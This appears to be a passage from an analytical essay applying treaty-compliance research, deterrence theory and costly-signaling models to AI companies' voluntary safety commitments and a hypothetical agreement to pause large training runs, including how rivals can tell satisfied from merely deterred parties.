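Vague terms and lack of capacity cannot explain some breaches. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers to 33,000 tons. The navies knew how much their ships weighed, yet two American carriers of this kind weighed about 36,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

Both schools cite oil pollution from tankers as support for their view. From 1954, an international treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it because hardly anyone could check. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep oil out of the discharged water. Compliance was close to 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues add that the officials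 could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The case shows that changing what the parties promise can make enforcement much easier, but not that monitoring or penalties alone would have been enough, since both improved together.

Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When governments agreed to much wider reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s, they removed that veto and made retaliation automatic unless the offender changed its practice or provided compensation. Downs and colleagues believe governments would not have agreed to the wider reductions without this stricter enforcement.

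### Fifty environmental agreements

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a broader test of 50 multilateral environmental agreements signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions, or only non-binding arbitration. Five had provisions too vague to classify, and ten named a specific sanction, a sanctioning procedure, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs and his coauthors scored each agreement for depth and enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores (1 would be a perfect correlation).

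This correlation is strong, but it relies on a measure of depth that Downs calls "admittedly crude". The measure compares behavior when the parties signed with behavior some years later, so it shows how much behavior changed rather than how much the agreement required. If a new technology reduced pollution in the meantime, the agreement would look deep even if it made no difference. Downs and colleagues had made much the same objection about the Montreal Protocol, noting that most of the reductions came before ratification. The correlation may also arise because governments that care more about a problem both write penalties into a treaty and do more to solve it.

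The test therefore supports only the conclusion that governments often attach penalties to the agreements that accompany large changes. It does not show that the penalties caused the changes. Downs points out that counting punishments cannot settle whether they did, because an effective threat prevents the violations that would be punished.

### Can a shallow agreement become deeper?

Chayes and Chayes had already answered part of the objection by arguing that a first agreement may have to be weak for everyone to join, and that the parties can demand more once they trust the arrangement. In 1985, governments promised only to cooperate on research and information about the ozone layer. Two years later, they agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the most important ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by that date. The depth of the 1985 agreement was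 a poor measure of its value, because most of that value lay in helping to bring about these stronger commitments.

Downs doubts that this is usually the best way to start. He compared fourteen of the fifty environmental agreements that began with broad membership, soft obligations and little enforcement with seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical stricter agreement achieved more cooperation, even after he allowed for size, while nearly a third of the softer ones seem to have achieved nothing. Membership in the stricter agreements also grew by an average of 308 percent. But seven agreements is a small sample, and large percentage growth is easier when an agreement starts with few members.

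Downs and colleagues make a larger concession to the managerial side in their 1996 paper. They think new technology, changes in prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For example, once American chemical companies had found substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, they had a reason to lobby for the ozone treaty. Downs and colleagues still favor work on enforcement because governments know more about how to penalize another government than how to change what it wants.

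### Do treaties constrain their members or select them?

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of a promise from the reasons for making it. Jana von Stein (2005) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. They do restrict such payments less than other countries do, but they may have accepted the article because they already intended to limit their restrictions.

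Von Stein used a statistical model to try to account for differences researchers could not observe directly, such as political will. She found that the treaty mostly *screened* countries, attracting those likely to comply anyway, and that the promise itself did little to *constrain* them. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins (2005) disputed her model's assumptions. They matched countries that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and found that acceptance still made a difference. They also argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain.

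Their method can match countries only on measured characteristics, while von Stein's depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones, so neither is conclusive. A treaty that only screens can still be useful because it shows who is already willing to comply, but it gives the other members little protection if one later changes its mind.

### How well AI companies have kept earlier promises

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Their commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

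In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

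A company could get a zero because it had published too little, even though most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce either and got points without doing anything.

The first seven companies to sign scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the scores reflect which companies chose to sign at least as much as any change in behavior that signing caused.

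At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies made a second set of promises. The twenty signatories agreed to define when a model's risks would be intolerable, to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not do so. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories.

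*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 54 percent, so every company could have scored higher by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

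These grades measure what the companies promised in 2025, not whether they kept those promises, and companies can revise their frameworks. Schaffelder and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company with such a framework can go years without an obvious breach even if it has not restrained itself at all.

### What the companies would have done anyway

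All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models could do. A company that sells a model wants customers to know this, so it would almost certainly have reported it without a promise. Reporting a model's limitations is less attractive to a company, and even OpenAI, the highest scorer, did not earn the point for it.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. The pledge to share information looks deeper because a company gives up some control with no obvious gain in sales. The low score fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, but it could also be low because other companies shared information privately.

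A low score does not necessarily mean that a commitment is deep. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and eleven got zero, yet a company that develops models has good reason to protect them from theft even if it has made no promise to do so. The scores may be low largely because companies keep their security arrangements secret.

The Seoul promise to adopt a safety framework changed little for the leading developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the promise drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. It may have mattered more for the other nine companies that published a framework, although they could also have been following the leaders or preparing for regulation.

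The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous seems much deeper, because a company that kept it might have to give up a model on which it had spent a fortune. But each company sets its own threshold for what is too dangerous. It can choose one so high that the promise never applies, or it could raise the threshold as its models get close. Perfect compliance would then show very little about whether the company would stop when stopping was expensive.

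### Telling inability from unwillingness

Some of the poor scores have innocent explanations. The White House asked every signatory to protect its model weights, even those that mostly do not develop models. It also asked them to protect children, without saying what that involved. Meta got credit for working with child-protection organizations, but end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, so its conduct is hard to classify as either compliance or a breach.

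The eight missing Seoul frameworks are harder to excuse. The obligation to publish one was clear, and the leading companies had already provided examples to copy. A small company might still have struggled to write a good framework, and one that had stopped building advanced models might have thought the promise no longer applied. But neither vague wording nor lack of capacity explains why a company still building those models would publish nothing. Most likely, it did not care enough or did not want outsiders to hold it to anything.

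Even vague wording and lack of capacity can be deliberate. Downs argues that negotiators often leave a term unclear because they could not agree on a clear one, and that a government can avoid an obligation by underfunding or neglecting the office responsible for it. Ambiguity also gives a violator an excuse. The parties should be glad to clear up a real misunderstanding, but they will probably resist if they disagreed from the beginning.

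This suggests a practical test for AI companies. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and specify what evidence would show compliance. Companies could then publish a progress report after six months. Those that struggled could get technical help, and those with real security concerns could show the evidence confidentially to an inspector. A company that still did not comply would have few excuses left, and even Chayes and Chayes would then allow coercion.

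The same test could apply to the White House Accord of 2026. A report from its auditors that every company has complied would mean much more if at least one company had to give up something it wanted to do.

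## Satisfied parties and parties that only appear satisfied

A company may give up something it badly wanted to do and pass its audit, but its rivals may still not know why it complied. They need to know, because a threat that restrains one company can achieve nothing with another, or even frighten it into racing.

A party is **satisfied** with an agreement if it would not break out even if nobody responded, meaning that its payoff from complying (C) is at least as high as its payoff from breaking out without a response (T). If T is higher, the party is dissatisfied. It has **concealed dissatisfaction** if it still appears to comply, either because the expected response deters it or because nobody has seen its violation.

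### Three other meanings of satisfaction

Theorists of war also divide states into satisfied and dissatisfied ones, but they don't all mean the same thing.

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) calls a state satisfied if it prefers the status quo to fighting. Suppose a state holds a share q of a disputed territory, would win all of it in a war with probability p, and would suffer losses worth c from fighting. If it cares only about its average result, it is dissatisfied when p − c is greater than q. With half the territory, a 60 percent chance of winning and losses of 0.15, it expects 0.45 from a war and is satisfied. If its chance of winning is 70 percent instead, it expects 0.55 and is dissatisfied.

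Since fighting is costly, two states that agree on the odds cannot both be dissatisfied. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, restate the test as a range. If the stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning and a war would cost each side 0.15, both are satisfied as long as the stronger state's share is between 0.55 and 0.85. This result requires the two states to agree on the odds. If each gave itself a 70 percent chance, both would be dissatisfied with an equal split.

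A companion paper, *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996), changes the baseline by defining a party as dissatisfied if it prefers an imposed settlement to what it would get by bargaining without that option. This matters when an agreement could create new benefits. A company might dislike its present terms but still not want to impose a settlement, because it expects better terms from talks.

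Zagare sets a stricter standard in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*. A "Defender" prefers the status quo to every other outcome, even getting its way without a fight, while a "Challenger" has a motive to upset it.

Power transition theory attributes major wars to the rise of a state that catches up with the leading one. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in 1958 and revised it with Jacek Kugler in 1980. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) describes the theory's dominant state as satisfied, because it controls the international order and designed it for its own benefit, and the rising challenger as dissatisfied. The theory assumes whether a state is satisfied from its position, whereas Powell derives this by comparing payoffs. Kugler and Zagare relax the assumptions somewhat by allowing for a dominant state that dislikes the order it created, and by considering what a state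 expects the status quo to become as well as what it is worth today.

Whether a company counts as satisfied therefore depends on whose definition is used. The payoffs in the last column come from the earlier illustration with L = 1.

| Usage | A party is satisfied if it prefers | A company with C = 0.5, T = 0.70, R = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff definition | Mutual restraint to an unanswered breakout, or is indifferent | Dissatisfied |
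| Powell | The status quo to open conflict | Satisfied |
| Zagare | The status quo to every other outcome | Dissatisfied |
| Power transition theory | The existing order as a whole | Depends on its position in that order |

Powell's test differs because any use of force in his model leads straight to war. Neither side can present the other with an accomplished fact, so T has no counterpart and the nearest comparison is between C and R. His test therefore identifies the parties that a credible threat of open conflict could restrain. Identifying the parties that need no threat at all requires comparing C with T.

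### Why the status quo matters to deterrence

Classical deterrence theory, the main body of Cold War thought on nuclear weapons, explained peace by the terrible harm war would cause and treated all states as largely alike. Zagare repeats Robert Jervis's remark that such theorists cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. One obvious explanation is that Americans are content with the border.

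Zagare and Marc Kilgour developed perfect deterrence theory partly to let states differ in this respect. In their unilateral deterrence game, a Challenger decides whether to demand a change. If it does, a Defender either concedes or resists. If the Defender resists, the Challenger either backs down or fights.

Suppose the Challenger likes a concession best, then a fight, then the status quo, and backing down least. The Defender would rather fight than concede. If the Defender resisted a demand, the Challenger would fight rather than back down. The Defender prefers that fight to conceding, so it would resist. The Challenger also prefers a fight to the status quo, so it makes the demand, and deterrence fails even though the Defender's threat to resist is credible.

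If the Challenger instead prefers the status quo to a fight, the same reasoning leads it not to challenge. Zagare calls a threat "capable" when the threatened party prefers the status quo to having the threat carried out, and he shows that deterrence always fails without a capable threat. But a capable threat is not enough, since the Challenger may expect the Defender to give in. Zagare (2023) thinks Russia might have invaded Ukraine even if Ukraine had kept its nuclear capability.

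One can make a threat capable by making conflict worse for the dissatisfied party or by making the status quo better for it. Suppose a pause is worth 0.15 to a company that is far behind, an open race 0.20, and an unanswered breakout 0.60. This is a deadlock, and threatening to race will not hold the company back, because it prefers a race to the pause. If the leader shares enough of its technology to raise the value of the pause to 0.25, the same threat can work. The company remains dissatisfied, because it would still prefer an unanswered breakout to the pause.

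Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, call a relationship stable if the status quo is likely to survive. By this definition, a stable agreement can include a party that hates it. Zagare cites a study of 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992, which found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones, even after allowing for relative strength and shifts in power. He argues that an imposed settlement leaves only one party to deter, while a negotiated one may leave two. If he is right, some of the longest periods of peace depended on deterring a loser that wanted to overturn the result.

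Powell finds that the probability of war depends on the gap between power and benefits, |p − q|, when the two sides choose their demands and neither knows how much the other would mind a war. If each side thinks the other's aversion to war is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the probability is |p − q| − |p − q|² up to a gap of one half. It is 9 percent for a gap of 0.1, 21 percent for 0.3 and 25 percent for 0.5 or more. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found no connection between dissatisfaction and war in one version of their model. Powell traces their result to an assumption that the size of each side's demand is fixed in advance.

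The exact figures depend on those assumed costs. The risk would still be zero with different costs when each side's share matches its power, whether or not the two sides are equally powerful.

### Four parties that look alike

Suppose Karim's bakery is dark on Sunday, as he and Ruth agreed. Ruth cannot tell from across the street which of four kinds of party Karim is.

- **Content.** Karim wants the day off and expects Ruth to take hers. He needs nothing from her.
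- **Content but afraid.** Karim wants the day off but suspects that Ruth will open. He keeps dough in the fridge and would have bread in the window an hour after her lights came on. He needs reassurance.
- **Dissatisfied and deterred.** Karim would love to be the only baker open, but he expects Ruth to retaliate. She has to keep looking out of the window, and he has to go on believing that she would respond.
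- **Dissatisfied and violating unseen.** Karim is selling bread from the back door. Ruth needs better monitoring, and then a response to what she finds.

An AI company that agreed to pause its largest training runs could be any of these, and its preparations might not reveal which. A company that is afraid has good reason to keep a training run ready to start in case its rival breaks the pause, and a deterred company has good reason to do the same in case its rival stops watching.

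A dissatisfied party can also be quiet because it is negotiating. In Powell's model, a dissatisfied state either accepts the other side's first offer or attacks. Leventoğlu and Tarar show that this follows from a rule that a state may attack only when the other side has just made an offer. When they let states attack at any time, a dissatisfied state that values the future enough may reject a poor offer and make a counteroffer instead of attacking. In the Agadir crisis of 1911, for example, Germany first demanded the whole French Congo in return for accepting French control of Morocco, and settled for much less without a war. A government that expects to lose office soon has less reason to wait. So the other parties can sometimes offer better terms instead of making threats, if they can find out what the dissatisfied party wants.

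### Can anyone count the successes of deterrence?

Political scientists have argued for decades about a similar problem. When a state makes a threat and no attack follows, the threat may have worked, or there may have been no attack to prevent.

Paul Huth and Bruce Russett (1984) collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another's ally or client and the protector threatened to fight back. They counted 31 as successes for deterrence. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein (1990) reviewed the same cases and accepted fewer than one in five as genuine tests of deterrence. In most of the others, they found no good evidence that the supposed attacker meant to attack or that the supposed protector had tried to deter it. Huth and Russett defended counting threats of force without proof that the attacker had decided to carry them out.

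Both sides have a point. Researchers who count every rival that didn't attack as deterred will credit threats for the restraint of states that never wanted to attack. But requiring proof of a plan to attack excludes threats so effective that nobody drew one up.

James Fearon, in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), identified a further difficulty that better archives would not remove. States consider the likely response before deciding whether to start a crisis. States that start one despite the defender's obvious commitment tend to be the most determined, so they are hard to stop with a further threat.

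A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 states would each like to seize a neighbor. If the neighbors have no allies, all 100 states start a crisis, and a last-minute threat from a protector stops 60 of them. If each neighbor has a publicly known ally, 85 states never start a crisis, and the other 15 are so determined that a threat stops only 3. The alliances raise the number of neighbors that escape attack from 60 to 88. But a researcher who looks only at crises would find that threats succeeded 60 percent of the time without alliances and 20 percent of the time with them. This may help explain why formal alliances did not seem to make threats more successful in Huth and Russett's cases.

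Zagare similarly objects that most tests of deterrence begin after a challenge has occurred and ignore how much the challenger valued the status quo. He cites Stephen Quackenbush's work (2011) as a rare exception. Quackenbush also included pairs of states that could have fought but stayed quiet, estimated their preferences, and found that their behavior generally fitted perfect deterrence theory.

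This design is better, but it depends on accurate estimates of preferences. Powell admits he has no good way to measure how much a state values the status quo. He notes that if states are indifferent to risk, using an earlier measure by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman amounts to assuming that every state holds an equal share.

The Cold War is open to the same doubt. Kugler and Zagare argue that there may have been no nuclear war simply because the conditions for one were absent. The United States had a nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union until about 1974 and did not attack, which makes sense if it was satisfied. That explanation works less well for the Soviet Union, which had a similar advantage over China during their bitter quarrel and did not attack either. If the Soviet Union was so dissatisfied that the United States had to deter it, something else must have kept it from attacking China.

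Kugler and Zagare criticize classical theorists for offering little explanation here beyond luck. In their own model, a stronger state stays quiet if it is either satisfied or averse to risk. But unless someone can establish satisfaction or risk aversion independently, almost any quiet period would fit the model.

### What a clean record reveals

A company's view of its rival should still improve somewhat after a period without violations. How much it should improve depends on whether a dissatisfied rival would have violated the agreement in that time, and whether anyone would have noticed.

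Suppose a company thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to be satisfied. A satisfied rival never violates the agreement, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. A dissatisfied rival may be cautious or bold. A cautious one violates the agreement in 10 percent of periods, and inspectors always catch it. A bold one violates it in half of all periods, but inspectors catch only a fifth of its violations. Inspectors therefore have a 10 percent chance of catching either kind in a given period (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the bold one), so both have a 90 percent chance of appearing compliant.

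After one clean period, the probability that the rival is satisfied is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.625

The company has learned very little. After ten independent clean periods, 0.9 becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take 25 clean periods. If each lasted three months, that would be more than six years, a long time in AI development.

The calculation is the same for both kinds of rival, but a bold rival is more dangerous. If the rival is cautious, a clean record means that no violation took place. If it is bold, each clean period has a 44 percent chance of containing a hidden violation, so ten clean periods contain more than four on average.

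| Dissatisfied rival violates | Inspectors catch | Chance it is satisfied after 1 clean period | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 50% of periods | Every violation | 75.0% | 99.9% |
| In 10% of periods | Every violation | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| In 50% of periods | One violation in five | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| In 1% of periods | Every violation | 60.2% | 62.4% |

Effective deterrence makes compliance weaker evidence that a party is satisfied. If a strong threat leads a dissatisfied rival to cut its violations from 10 percent of periods to 1 percent, observers learn about as much from ten periods without a violation as they previously did from one. The agreement is safer, but the parties know less about how well it would hold without the threat. Better monitoring can have the same effect, because a bold rival that learns of it may become cautious.

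The calculation also assumes that the ten periods are independent, which is generous. Suppose that the bold rival has an 80 percent chance of having a site that inspectors will never discover, and that inspectors catch every violation if it has no such site. The chance of one clean period is the same as before (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). But if the first inspection missed a hidden data center, the next nine will miss it too. Ten clean periods therefore raise the probability that the rival is satisfied to only 65 percent, and more inspections of the same kind would hardly raise it further.

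Honest mistakes weaken the evidence further. If a satisfied company also broke the rules by accident in 10 percent of periods, and inspectors always noticed, a clean record would not help show whether a company was satisfied. The parties would need other evidence, such as a concession that would harm a dissatisfied party's interests.

### Two ways to misjudge a rival

A company that cannot tell whether its rival is satisfied with the agreement or only deterred from violating it may threaten a satisfied rival or trust a deterred one. Either mistake can cause the agreement to break down.

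Threatening a satisfied party deters nothing, because the party would not have broken out anyway, and the threat can do harm in two ways. One is by making the party afraid. In the earlier illustration with L = 3, each side prefers restraint as long as it is more than 43 percent sure that the other will hold back. Suppose a satisfied company is 60 percent sure, and then its rival assembles a huge computing cluster to punish any violation. The rival could just as well use the cluster to break out itself. If the company's confidence drops to 40 percent, it will race.

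Pressure can also make the agreement itself less attractive. With L = 3, C is 0.5 and T is 0.40. If the rival imposes export controls or intrusive inspections that reduce C by 0.15 even while the company complies, C falls to 0.35, below T, and the company becomes dissatisfied. Kugler and Zagare warn of a similar effect in the nuclear competition, where they argue that failed attempts to gain an advantage reduce both trust and commitment to the status quo.

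Trusting a deterred party is dangerous for the opposite reason. With L = 1, C is 0.5, T is 0.70 and R is 0.125. If a breakout meets a response with probability a, and the response turns it into an open race, the expected payoff from breaking out is

0.70 × (1 − a) + 0.125 × a

This is below 0.5 only if a is above about 35 percent. At 50 percent, breaking out is worth 0.41, so the company complies. Suppose its rival takes years of compliance as proof of good will, sends the inspectors home and lets its own ability to respond decay. If a falls to 20 percent, breaking out is worth 0.59, and the company can then break the agreement even though its goals have not changed.

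The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that threats can both provoke a crisis and help end it. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Lebow and Stein argue that American missiles in Turkey and boasts of nuclear superiority helped provoke Nikita Khrushchev into sending missiles to Cuba. Zagare thinks the two sides compromised because Soviet leaders had come to believe that the United States would remove the missiles from Cuba by force if necessary. These claims are compatible, since Khrushchev may have felt threatened before the crisis and been deterred during it. A policy that ignored either possibility could have gone badly wrong.

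Which mistake to risk depends on how harmful each would be. If a company is 60 percent sure that its rival is satisfied, it should keep its threat as long as dropping it against a dissatisfied rival would do more than 1.5 times the expected harm of keeping it against a satisfied one. After the ten clean periods in the example, that threshold rises to 4.3. Even then, the threat might well be worth keeping, because a single unanswered breakout in AI could be decisive.

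Zagare's preferred policy partly avoids the choice by offering cooperation for as long as the other side cooperates and threatening to withdraw it otherwise. In his models, most cases of successful deterrence depend on strategies like this, and an unconditionally hard or soft line generally does not produce a stable relationship. He also cites Huth's finding that firm but flexible bargaining often succeeded in real crises, although Fearon's objection applies to that evidence too.

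A threat of this kind does little harm to a satisfied party, as long as that party believes the threat is conditional. A party that is content but afraid is the most likely to doubt this, so the preparations behind the threat should look as little as possible like preparations for a breakout. A promise to let inspectors into a reserve computing cluster might help, but it would do nothing about a rival that is already secretly violating the agreement.

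### How a satisfied party becomes dissatisfied

A state correctly judged to be satisfied can become dissatisfied if its power grows. In Powell's terms, a state with half the territory and a war cost of 0.1 is satisfied when its chance of winning is 50 percent, since a war would bring it only 0.4. If its chance grows to 65 percent, a war would bring it 0.55, and it becomes dissatisfied even though its territory hasn't changed. Powell's model keeps the balance of power fixed, so it does not cover how the two sides would behave during such a shift.

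Power transition theorists have disagreed about when a rising state challenges the leading one. Organski at first thought it might attack before it caught up. He and Kugler later found that all the historical challenges came after the rising state had overtaken the leader, and that only about half of these transitions led to a major war. A rising state could therefore appear satisfied for decades because it was too weak to mount a challenge. An AI company that is two years behind may appear satisfied for a similar reason. It gains little from a secret six-month training run, but it could gain a great deal from one once it is only a month behind.

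A change of leadership can matter as much as a change in strength. Kugler and Zagare consider two equally powerful states in a prisoner's dilemma, each able and willing to answer a challenge. If both judge the situation accurately and think several moves ahead, the status quo holds. Suppose one of them then gets a leader who is inclined to take risks. They assume that such a leader overestimates his own strength and expects the other side to give in, so he challenges it, the other side resists, and war follows. In their model, though, a risk-taking leader who is satisfied with the status quo leaves it alone.

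Treating a taste for risk as a mistake about strength is a little odd, since some people who gamble understand the odds. But a new chief executive could plausibly have the same effect on an AI agreement, even if the company's technology and finances had not changed.

A party's estimate of the danger of racing can also change. An alarming incident could make a dissatisfied company satisfied, at least for a while, and good news about safety could have the opposite effect. In the illustration with L = 3, if new safety research persuades a company that racing alone carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, its T rises from 0.40 to 0.60, which is above C.

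Suppose the danger of a mutual race falls by the same proportion, from 25 percent to about 17 percent. Both sides would still do far better under the pause, which is worth 0.5 to each, than in a race, which is worth −0.08. But the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so reassurance is no longer enough and the pause also needs a response to violations.

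## Signals and offers that reveal a party's real preferences

A company that relies on a clean record to show whether its rival is satisfied may have to wait years. It can learn faster if the rival does something a dissatisfied party would refuse to do, or if the company makes the rival an offer that satisfied and dissatisfied parties would answer differently.

### Why statements are not enough

Ruth could ask Karim whether he would open on Sundays if she never found out. He will say no if he is content to stay closed, but also if he is selling bread from the back door, because he wants her to stop looking. She therefore learns nothing from his answer. Game theorists call a statement **cheap talk** when the speaker gives up nothing by making it.

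Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can convey information, and that it can convey more when the speaker's interests are closer to the listener's. But even when both parties are satisfied, each would promise restraint whether or not it meant to show any. In the illustration with L = 3, a party that has decided to race out of fear gets 0.40 if its rival holds back and −0.375 if the rival races too, so it gains by persuading the rival to hold back.

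### What a signal has to cost

A signal separates the two types if a satisfied party gains by sending it and a dissatisfied party loses. Each party's gain is its benefit from being trusted minus what it gives up to send the signal.

Suppose being trusted is worth 2 to a satisfied party, because its rival stops preparing for a race, and 5 to a party that plans to exploit the trust, because it can also break out while nobody is watching.

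| Signal | Cost to satisfied party | Its net gain | Cost to exploiter | Its net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| An expense of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| An expense of 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Open inspection | 1 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

The satisfied party will not pay the expense of 3, but the exploiter will, because it still comes out ahead. No other expense that is the same for both would deter only the exploiter, since it would have to be below 2 for the satisfied party to pay and above 5 for the exploiter to refuse.

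Open inspection works as a signal because a party with something to hide loses more from it. Both parties lose 1 to the nuisance of being inspected, but the exploiter also loses its hidden option, worth 5. Similarly, Karim could give Ruth a key to his shop with little loss if he were content, but not if he were serving customers at the back door.

The inspection has to be thorough, though. If it removes only half of the hidden option, the exploiter loses 3.5 but still gains 1.5 overall, so it will accept. With these numbers, the exploiter would prefer to refuse only if inspectors removed more than 80 percent of the option.

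A refusal is harder to interpret, because even the satisfied party would refuse if inspection also exposed trade secrets or security weaknesses and so reduced its payoff by 2.5.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make its commitments more believable by tying its own hands (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compared this with a second method, sinking costs. A leader sinks costs by paying for something now, such as mobilizing troops, and bears that expense whatever happens later. A leader ties hands by setting up a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise.

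Fearon's model concerns threats. In its equilibria, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon found the absence of bluffing puzzling, since real leaders sometimes bluff.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that the two methods differ in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal. The examples here apply them to an AI agreement.

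| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: abandoning a half-finished training run | Reducible cost: a deposit that comes back if the sender complies |
| **Paid later** | Installment cost: funding an inspectorate for ten years | Tied hands: a contract with a penalty for breach |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

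For reassurance, the right-hand column matters most, because a cost that depends on later conduct can fall mainly on a party that means to cheat. Suppose each party in the earlier example leaves a deposit of 6. A satisfied party gets it back and loses only the use of the money. An exploiter gains 5 by cheating but loses the 6 if caught, so the deposit deters it only if the chance of being caught is above 83 percent. With a deposit of 12, a 42 percent chance is enough. But a satisfied party that fears a false alarm also risks more with a larger deposit.

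Tied hands can also work without revealing a party's preferences. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a breakout, a dissatisfied party will agree to it and then comply, just as a satisfied one would. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars had often confused committing a state to a course of action with signaling what it wants. An AI company that signs a contract with a heavy penalty gives its rivals a reason to expect compliance, but they still do not know what it would do without the penalty.

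### Building trust in small steps

Parties that distrust each other can start by cooperating on something small. The central result of Kydd's model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and Yoder and Haynes restate it with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

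A trustworthy party prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other, so it is satisfied in the sense used here. Its payoffs are C = 2, T = 1, R = 0 and S = −1. An untrustworthy party has C and T the other way round (C = 1, T = 2). The game then has four steps:

1. Each party knows its own type and believes that the other is satisfied with probability t, its level of trust.
2. In the first round, both choose at the same time whether to hold back or advance. The payoffs are those above multiplied by α, the weight of the first round.
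3. Each sees what the other did and revises its trust.
4. In the second round, they choose again, now for the full payoffs. A dissatisfied party always advances. A satisfied party holds back only if it now thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to be satisfied and to hold back too.

Suppose that t is one third, and that each party would take restraint in the first round as proof that the other is satisfied. A party's expected payoff over both rounds is then:

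| Weight of first round (α) | Satisfied, holds back | Satisfied, advances | Dissatisfied, holds back | Dissatisfied, advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When little is at stake in the first round, even the dissatisfied party holds back, giving up a small gain to exploit its rival's trust later. Restraint then doesn't show whether a party is satisfied. When a great deal is at stake, even the satisfied party advances, because it fears losing so much to a dissatisfied rival. When the stakes are between these extremes, only the satisfied party holds back, so each party learns from the first round whether its rival is satisfied.

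With these payoffs, if t is below one half, the first round separates the types when α is between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). This range is never empty because both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only the dissatisfied type gives up a gain by not exploiting the rival. Kydd concluded that satisfied states can reassure each other however little trust they start with. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) found that small cooperative gestures can also build trust among more than two players.

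However, the range of workable values for α can be very narrow. It runs from 0.67 to 2 when trust is one third, but only from 0.20 to 0.25 when trust is 10 percent. At that level, parties that misjudge the stakes slightly will learn nothing or frighten each other off.

High trust creates a different danger. If t is at least one half, a satisfied party will hold back in the second round even if it learned nothing from the first. A dissatisfied party can therefore behave well while little is at stake and break out when the stakes rise.

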